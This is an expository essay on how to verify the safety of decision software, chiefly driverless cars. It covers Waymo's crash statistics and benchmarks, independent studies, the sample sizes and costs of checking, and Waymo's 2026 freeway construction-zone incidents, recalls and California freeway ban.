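Pyae notes that in many settings where software supports a decision, the user cannot verify its advice at the time. A passenger cannot test a car's software as a lorry pulls out, and most patients cannot read their own scans. Other people can check the system for them, either before it goes into use or by examining its past decisions.

This doesn't help when nobody ever learns the right answer. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts that he will flee, no one finds out whether he would have. Researchers can test the software's predictions on defendants whom judges released, but those defendants may differ from the ones who stayed in jail.

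At the other extreme, some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes an instant. For tasks like this, people can safely rely even on a system they don't understand.

If no one can check the system, the principle implies that people should rely on it only for decisions that do little harm or can be reversed. For the defendant, that might mean an early hearing before a second judge who has not seen the software's prediction. This would be slower and more expensive, and the software would no longer save some agencies time or money.

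### The cost of delay

If a machine is safer than the people it replaces, every month that checking delays its use leads to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars onto the roads when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

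This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection but a weaker one against verification, because the model assumes that the cars are 10% safer, which somebody has to establish.

Suppose driverless cars could take over a share of driving in which 4,000 people die each year. A regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that the cars would reduce those deaths by 10%, saving 400 lives a year, and a 30% chance that they would increase them by 20%, costing 800. Releasing the cars would then save an average of 0.7 × 400 − 0.3 × 800 = 40 lives a year. If a year of either testing or ordinary use would settle the question, the regulator has three options:

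| Policy | Expected lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Release the cars now and never check | 400 |
| Test for a year, then release them only if they are safer | 2,520 |
| Release them now, check for a year, and withdraw them if they are more dangerous | 2,560 |

Waiting a year leads to 40 more deaths on average, while failing to check leads to more than 2,000. The best policy is to release the cars and check them at the same time, but only by a small margin. If the chance that the cars are safer were 60% instead of 70%, the first year of use would add 80 deaths on average, and testing first would be better. If the cars are dangerous, releasing them now also means 800 more people die before the regulator withdraws them. A smaller fleet would put fewer people at risk but would take longer to provide the same evidence.

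The harm caused by delay is a good reason to pay for faster checking, but it justifies less checking only when the remaining uncertainty is too small to affect the decision.

### How much to check

A check on a single decision is worth making when

error rate × loss from an error × chance of catching it > cost of the check.

If an AI agent that processes invoices gets 1% of them wrong and each error costs $2,000, the average loss is $20 per invoice. A check that costs $5 per invoice and catches 80% of errors saves an average of $16, for a net gain of $11. If the reviewer is tired or rushed and catches only 10%, the same check saves $2, for a net loss of $3. The check breaks even when the reviewer catches 25% of errors, so a company should measure how many its reviewers catch before paying them to look at every invoice.

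The same rule shows why institutions should do much of the checking. If a robotaxi has a serious crash once in a million rides and each crash does $10 million of harm, the average loss is $10 per ride. A safety driver who added $20 to the cost of each ride would not be worth it even if she prevented every crash. But suppose engineers ran a $5 million test, which no single passenger could arrange, and it led them to fix the cause of a tenth of those crashes. The fix would save an average of $1 per ride, so the test would pay for itself after five million rides.

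Under the rule, a dollar of harm counts the same whoever suffers it, so it makes no difference whether a pedestrian agreed to the risk. People also need an error rate to apply the rule, and they often don't know it until they have done some checking. Early checks are therefore worth more than the losses they prevent, because they also help people decide how much to check later.

A reviewer can estimate the error rate by examining a random sample of cases. The arithmetic is the same as for a passenger's uneventful rides. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of cases, the reviewer needs a sample of at least 299, because the chance that all n cases are free of the fault, 0.99^n, first falls below 0.05 at n = 299.

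| How common the fault is | Cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting it | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1,495 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $14,975 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | About $15 million |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she notices 80% of errors, she needs to review 373 cases to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of cases, and if she notices only 10%, she needs to review 2,995.

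Random sampling works well for invoices but badly for harms that occur once in a million cases. A sample of 299 cases would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of including one. At 1,000 cases a day, reviewing three million would take more than eight years, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then. If the cases come from live use, the harm has already happened by the time the reviewer finds it.

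Testers can get by with fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose all of a car's serious crashes happen on the 1% of rides in which someone steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car fails in one in 10,000 of these encounters. That is still one crash in a million rides, but testers who recreate the encounter need only about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, although they have to think of the situation first. A modest random sample of rides can reveal common faults that nobody predicted, but to find rare ones, testers have little alternative to recording what happens across the whole fleet.

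## How the safety of a driverless car can be verified

A fleet's crash record is the most direct evidence of how safe its cars are, but it has to drive much further to produce good evidence about deaths than about injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

In 2013, 1.09 people died in US road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

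The fleet has to drive farther if someone dies. Let m be the average number of deaths over a given distance at the human rate. The chance that a fleet only as safe as human drivers has no deaths over that distance is e^(−m). The chance that it has at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), and the chance that it has at most two is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2). Setting each chance to 5% and solving for m gives the distance the fleet has to drive in each case.

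| Deaths in the fleet's record | Deaths at the human rate (m) | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. If a fleet's true death rate were the same as that of human drivers, it would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20%. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish their cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them. They also pointed out that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count.

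When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, each additional death adds roughly eight or nine months of driving to the requirement.

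### Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. Shaban, a reporter for NBC Bay Area, found in federal records that this was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

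In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and fled. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) quotes the company as saying its car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian.

In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a man who had walked into the road and threw him into the path of a Waymo car. Waymo told CBS News that its car had slowed to about 5 mph and that the man struck its left rear (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). Alvarez adds that the car had detected the man from about 150 feet away and that police considered nobody at fault (*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, 2026).

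None of these accounts suggests that a Waymo caused a death, but much of the information about what the cars did comes from Waymo. The total may also be higher than three. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash involving two Waymos on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Only the San Francisco and Tempe crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. With two deaths, Waymo would need to drive 578 million miles to show that its death rate was no higher than the national one, and it has driven less than half of that.

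The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes motorways, rural roads, lorries and motorcycles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that compared Waymo with human drivers in the same urban areas, provides figures for a closer comparison. On roads other than motorways, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver.

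At that rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crash involvements in 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. Drivers no safer than the local average would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the difference favours Waymo but falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The comparison is also rough because the human figures cover earlier years and do not reflect which streets Waymo's cars use most. Waymo does not yet publish its own comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low.

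### Why injuries settle more than deaths

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a fleet needs fewer miles to measure its injury rate. The table gives Waymo's rates per million miles, its benchmark for human drivers, and the distance a fleet would have to drive without any such crash to show that it was no worse than the benchmark.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Crash-free miles needed |
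|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 14 million |

At the benchmark rate, Waymo would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries over the whole distance, including 58 with a serious injury or a death. It had about 180, including three with a serious injury or a death. Chance can't explain a gap as large as the one between three and 58, even though three is a small number. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in these more serious crashes runs from about 85% to 99%.

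The largest reductions are at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with a benchmark of 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169, and these made up almost half of its injury crashes.

A large fall in serious injuries suggests that deaths have fallen too, but not necessarily by as much. Two of Waymo's three most serious crashes were presumably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. If deaths had also fallen by 95%, we would expect Waymo to have had about 0.3 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would have been only about 4%. Deaths may have fallen less because a driverless car can avoid causing a serious crash but can't always escape one caused by another driver, particularly when it is stationary. With only two fatal crashes, this apparent difference could still be due to chance.

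### How Waymo estimates the human crash rate

Waymo needs only a count of crashes and miles to calculate its own cars' crash rate, but the human benchmark requires more judgement. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, and divides the number of passenger vehicles involved by the miles such vehicles travelled. It counts vehicles rather than crashes because its own rate is also per vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles.

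Drivers do not report every crash to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor injuries. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, based on an estimate from the US road-safety regulator, and divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This raises the human benchmark from about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Without the correction, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer by those measures than they are.

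Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark to account for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2, the rate human drivers would average on the same mix of streets. If the fleet had one injury crash per million miles, its rate would be 64% below the unadjusted average and 81% below the adjusted one.

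Comparing Waymo's benchmarks with those in the IIHS study shows the effect of this adjustment. The IIHS study averaged over whole urban areas and did not correct for unreported crashes. All figures are injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's benchmark | The same, without the reporting correction | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
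| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two methods agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco. This is most likely because Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars do most of their driving, while the IIHS average includes quieter places around the bay. The benchmarks also cover different periods. Waymo's method is better for judging its cars on the streets they use, but the result depends more on the company's model. With the IIHS benchmark and the same correction for unreported crashes, Waymo would have 64% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco instead of 90% fewer.

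All these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. If a Waymo brakes sharply for no good reason and the car behind hits it, the crash counts against Waymo. So does a crash in which a drunk driver hits a Waymo at a red light. The benchmark counts human drivers' crashes in the same way, so the comparison is fair and doesn't depend on the company's opinion of who was to blame.

### Who checks the count

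Waymo does this analysis itself, but it takes its crash data from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which a car's automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, companies had to report almost any physical contact. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage, bringing it closer to the reporting threshold for human drivers.

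A raw count of these reports would make robotaxis look dangerous. One company reported that a car had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 crashes reported from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them to the police.

Waymo would struggle to hide many serious crashes. It publishes the report number of every crash in its analysis, so other researchers can look for omissions. NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports seem incomplete, and other drivers, hospitals and the police often know about injuries.

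Waymo's mileage is harder to check, because only Waymo reports it and no federal rule requires a company to report how far its cars have driven. But a modest exaggeration would not change the conclusion. Waymo's injury rate would be as high as the benchmark only if its cars had driven no more than 48 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance it reports.

The analysis also omits crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. If a robotaxi swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the collision may not appear in Waymo's crash rate.

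Waymo's researchers have published their method in a scientific journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles and found 79% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks. Waymo repeated that figure to Claims Journal for *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Peer reviewers can judge a method, but they don't normally check the crash counts themselves.

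Waymo's estimates have stayed much the same since then. In March 2026, after 170 million miles, it reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. After 271.3 million miles, its estimates were 82% and 95%. But each update includes all the earlier miles, so the consistency between updates is weaker evidence than consistent results from separate studies would be.

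### What outside researchers have found

The IIHS study is the most useful outside check on Waymo's analysis. Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives themselves and decided which crashes a person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate, even though the researchers used a different benchmark.

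The reports on seven crashes did not give the severity of any injuries. Even if all seven had injured someone, Waymo would still have had 72% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Its cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers, though that difference could be due to chance.

Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there. The study checks Waymo's analysis more than its data, because the researchers relied on company crash reports and Waymo's mileage figures.

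Insurance claims provide data that doesn't depend on what a company tells the regulator, because people have a financial reason to make a claim when a Waymo damages their car. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare the claims other people made against its cars with those made against human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, summarises the results for 25.3 million miles. There were nine claims for property damage, compared with about 75 expected for the general population of drivers (88% fewer), and two for injuries, compared with about 25 (92% fewer).

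Part of such a gap could come from Waymo's use of recent cars, since newer models have features such as automatic braking. But compared with human drivers in the newest cars, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. These studies are better evidence than Waymo's word alone, though Waymo has an interest in the results of any study it helps to produce.

Another approach compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, which doesn't require mileage data. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used an AI model to classify the crash reports of every company that files under the Standing General Order. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. In the more serious rear-end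 crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle.

This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people do, because a car that crashed ten times as often as a person would look identical to one that crashed a tenth as often if both had the same mix of crash types. The comparison does agree with Waymo's data, in which crashes at intersections and single-vehicle crashes fell the most.

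It also exposed a weakness in every study that relies on crash narratives, which the companies write themselves. Data on where the vehicles made contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the AI model agreed in only 7 after reading the narratives. Human readers may be less easily swayed, but they depend on the same text. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* drew on reports of 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that a surprising number involved serious mistakes by other drivers. That is plausible because Waymos hit other vehicles at low rates, but the narratives may somewhat favour the company.

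Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Jang found that, across all companies, this accounted for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes hurt somebody. But it can't explain most of Waymo's lower injury rate, because airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo is carrying anyone, and its rate of crashes with a deployed airbag was 82% lower, the same reduction as for crashes with injuries.

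### What an average can hide

A driverless car can have a low crash rate and still make dangerous mistakes in particular situations, because a mistake affects the rate only if it leads to a crash. Austin's school district has reported that several Waymos passed school buses that were stopped for children. The NTSB opened an investigation, although the incident it describes, on 12 January 2026, did not involve a crash.

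The NTSB is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The crash adds one to about 180 injury crashes, so it barely changes the crash rate. It could still be important if investigators find that the cars drive too fast near schools, because the same software drives the whole fleet. Investigators can learn why a car failed by studying a single crash, but not from a crash rate.

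The published rates also cover only some of the places where Waymo drives. They exclude motorways, where 13 Waymo cars reportedly entered closed construction zones in April and May 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's page on the *Waymo Driver*. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the rates don't show how the cars would handle it.

Results for a new city can look more certain than they are. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two over that distance and have none about 15% of the time.

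Jang's insurance study considers how far an insurer should rely on a city's own record when estimating its crash rate. The weight given to that record ranges from 0, which means ignoring it and using evidence from elsewhere, to 1, which means relying on it alone. The four cities in the study had about 116 million miles between them, and their weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even with that many miles, an insurer should give more weight to other evidence than to a city's own record. Software updates create the same problem, since a new version has no record of its own. Waymo combines data from all its versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse.

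The choice of standard also matters, because average human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a description of how people really drive, but warn that beating it does not by itself make a car safe. A sober person deciding whether to drive home or take a robotaxi would learn more from a comparison with sober drivers. Waymo has not calculated a crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober and drunk people drive.

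### Companies that do not publish their mileage

No robotaxi company other than Waymo publishes enough mileage data for researchers to calculate a comparable US crash rate. Of the 159 crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported, 89 involved Waymos, 50 involved cars from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, and 10 involved cars from Zoox, another robotaxi developer. At least nine of the ten Zoox cars had a human driver aboard.

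Ten crashes could reflect good or bad driving, depending on how many miles the cars drove. Human drivers in the study had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so Zoox's cars would match them if they had driven 2.5 million miles. Their crash rate would be a quarter of the human rate at 10 million miles and five times the human rate at half a million.

There is even less evidence about the safety of Tesla's cars. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance system, in two kinds of traffic situation, and it avoided a collision in both. The test was too small to establish how safe this supervised system is, and it did not involve Tesla's robotaxis. Waymo's record is not evidence that other companies' cars are safe, because they have different sensors and software.

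NHTSA could solve much of this problem by requiring every company to report its miles by month and place, and whether a human driver was on board. Teoh and colleagues recommend this, along with a single report for each crash, with fewer redactions. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could begin, and they do not think researchers can keep reading every narrative as fleets grow.

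### Evidence before a car carries passengers

A crash record can't protect the people who are on the road while a company collects it. Before deployment, companies mainly rely on simulations and track tests, which let them repeat dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every collision. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. This suggests that the software avoids many of the human mistakes that cause fatal crashes. It provides little evidence about mistakes that only a machine would make, because crashes between human drivers don't include them. The results also depend on whether the simulated cars and people behave realistically.

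Waymo also uses simulations to compare its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. This is a higher standard than the average driver, but Waymo cannot apply it to its crash record.

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that a car poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of one city. The company divides this into narrower claims, such as that the car can turn left safely across oncoming traffic. It must support each one, for instance with measurements of how far away the sensors detect an approaching motorcycle and results from simulated turns. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, provides methods for assessing the whole argument.

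A safety case lets an assessor see which evidence supports which claim and look for gaps. The main risk is that the company leaves out a hazard nobody thought of, or chooses tests that its car is likely to pass. Later experience on the road can expose such errors. If a company claims in its safety case that its car stops for school buses, each bus the car illegally passes is evidence against the claim. Waymo similarly uses its crash data to check the process by which it approved its cars.

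Outsiders can rarely examine the argument in detail. Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan found in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) that companies disclose little about their test procedures. The researchers propose a driving test that an independent organisation could run without knowing how a car's software works.

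One part resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian, in situations of varying difficulty. The testers set the difficulty by comparing how hard the car has to brake with how hard human drivers braked in recorded traffic. They run every situation three times, and the car fails a skill if it collides even once.

The other part places the car in simulated traffic, where it meets situations the testers did not choose individually. Crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, so the simulation makes other road users behave dangerously more often, then corrects for this when counting crashes. If it makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The testers can then estimate the normal crash rate from far fewer simulated miles. As a check, they simulated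 human drivers in ordinary traffic and got 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real local rate of 3.00.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the same team applied the test to Autoware.Universe, a free, open-source driving system. The system passed the test for 6 of the 14 skills. It had a collision in 79% of cases in which a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crossed away from a marked crossing. In simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The test also revealed that the system sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

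Autoware is a research system, and the team acknowledges that it may not drive as well as commercial ones. The trial therefore shows that the test can identify a poor driver, but not that it can tell a very good driver from one that is slightly too dangerous. Autoware passed the test for vehicles cutting in front of it, avoiding a collision in all 36 situations. It could still crash in up to 8% of such situations, by the same bound that applies to a passenger's uneventful rides.

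## How permission to drive should follow the evidence

Evidence that a driverless car is safe comes from a particular operating domain and software version. When a company adds a new kind of road, expands to a colder city or releases a major update, part of that evidence stops applying. A car that detects cyclists well in Phoenix will probably detect them in Dallas too, but its Phoenix record is little help in judging how it will handle ice.

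Faults can also be specific to one version of the software. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars because of collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recall covered software older than the release of 7 November 2024, so Waymo had issued a newer version six months before the recall. Regulators could not demand another 271 million miles of driving after every update, but they can ask which hazards an update or extension affects and require new evidence about those.

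### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo had been testing its cars on California's freeways since at least August 2024, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*, which summarises reporting by The Verge. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025.

At that point Waymo had a good crash record on ordinary streets, but its published crash rates left out freeways. Freeways have few of the intersections where its cars do best compared with human drivers, and mistakes there happen at higher speeds. Cones and temporary signs can also conflict with a car's map. Better verification before the launch would have included published results for lane closures, by day and by night.

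In the same month, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) extended Waymo's permit to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo had never carried passengers in most of this territory. It still needed a second agency's approval for San Diego, but the DMV largely let the company decide how fast to expand.

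Waymo's cars then repeatedly drove into closed lanes and roadworks.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closed lanes or roadworks | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Paused freeway rides, then recalled 3,871 cars in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving on 6 November |
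| 9 November | 3 | Paused freeway rides nationally on 11 November, then recalled 4,488 cars |

In April the cars drove past signs marking ramps as closed. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), an internal safety committee reviewed these incidents and decided on the response. In May the cars drove between cones, either because the software did not recognise the roadworks or because it prioritised avoiding other hazards. An outside reviewer in April might have asked whether cars that missed closed ramps would also miss closed lanes, and had Waymo test for both before the cars returned.

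Waymo gave three free rides to a passenger, Elliot Slade, after a May trip in which he said his car sped through roadworks while police chased it. He thought he and his fiancée would die, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

### Who checked the June fix

Waymo owns its cars and can update their software remotely, so a recall of this kind does not send them to a garage. The June update was meant to help the cars recognise roadworks, give roadworks priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone.

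Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, perhaps because the cars returned before passengers did.

In the first version of its recall report, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms. It gave the details in an amended version from 2 July, a week after its cars began returning to freeways. NHTSA acknowledged the recall in a letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), which asked Waymo to check that the details matched its own records. Neither version of the report includes test results. Waymo may have shown regulators more in private, but these documents give outsiders only the company's judgement that the fix was good enough.

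Waymo would have needed its cars to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that they would enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could have staged some of these encounters on a track and simulated the rest, with an independent tester choosing some of the layouts. It could also have put safety drivers back in the cars until the cars had encountered enough real closures.

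### The November ban

Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in the Bay Area. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, and a video of it spread widely.

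On 6 November, Waymo tightened its operating limits so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* reports that three cars entered lanes closed off by cones three days later. Waymo had also tried operational changes and new software by then, and its cars had still entered closed lanes after each.

On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The agency will review the evidence, most of which will presumably come from Waymo. Waymo itself decided to pause freeway rides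 in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers both the fifth-generation system, which Waymo had already recalled in June, and the newer sixth-generation system. Waymo had no final fix for this problem as of 30 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

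The other recall followed a collision on 8 May. A Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost six months after the collision and before it filed the recall.

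*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a statement in which Waymo described the two recalls as "standard steps". It is reasonable for a company to keep finding and fixing faults in complex software, but a failure that recurs after a fix is also evidence about how the company decides that a fix works.

### Why a car can have a good record and still be a hazard

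Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the recent incidents in roadworks had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also points to its overall safety record. Both points can be true, and the DMV can still be right about the hazard.

The lack of collisions is weak evidence because there were so few incidents. If each car that enters a closed lane has the same chance of a collision, 11 entries without one do not rule out a chance as high as 24%. The true uncertainty is greater because several cars made the same mistake on the same day, possibly in the same place. It may have been luck that no workers were in their way.

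A fleet's average can also remain good if such a mistake injures someone. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 4.8 crashes with serious or fatal injuries by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's cars would have about 0.2 at their usual rate. If one of the 11 cars had seriously injured a road worker, Waymo's total would have risen to about 1.2, still roughly three quarters below the benchmark. This comparison is rough because the benchmark excludes freeways.

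Raw crash counts, by contrast, can make a company look more dangerous than it is. *California to Waymo* (2026), from the truckers' trade publication Land Line, reports that Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. Waymo probably drives most of the state's driverless miles, so it would account for most of the crashes even if it were the safest company. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's own analysis found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

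### Failures that crash rates did not predict

Waymo's problem with school buses also persisted after a fix. Its cars sometimes stopped for a bus but set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Austin's school district listed 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but the district then counted at least five more violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

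In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. The school district recorded violations whether or not they caused a crash, and its count was valuable because it let people outside Waymo test the company's claim.

Waymo's cars also had trouble with flooding. On faster roads, a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April, an empty car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, and NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report once it was ready. In May, Waymo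 paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

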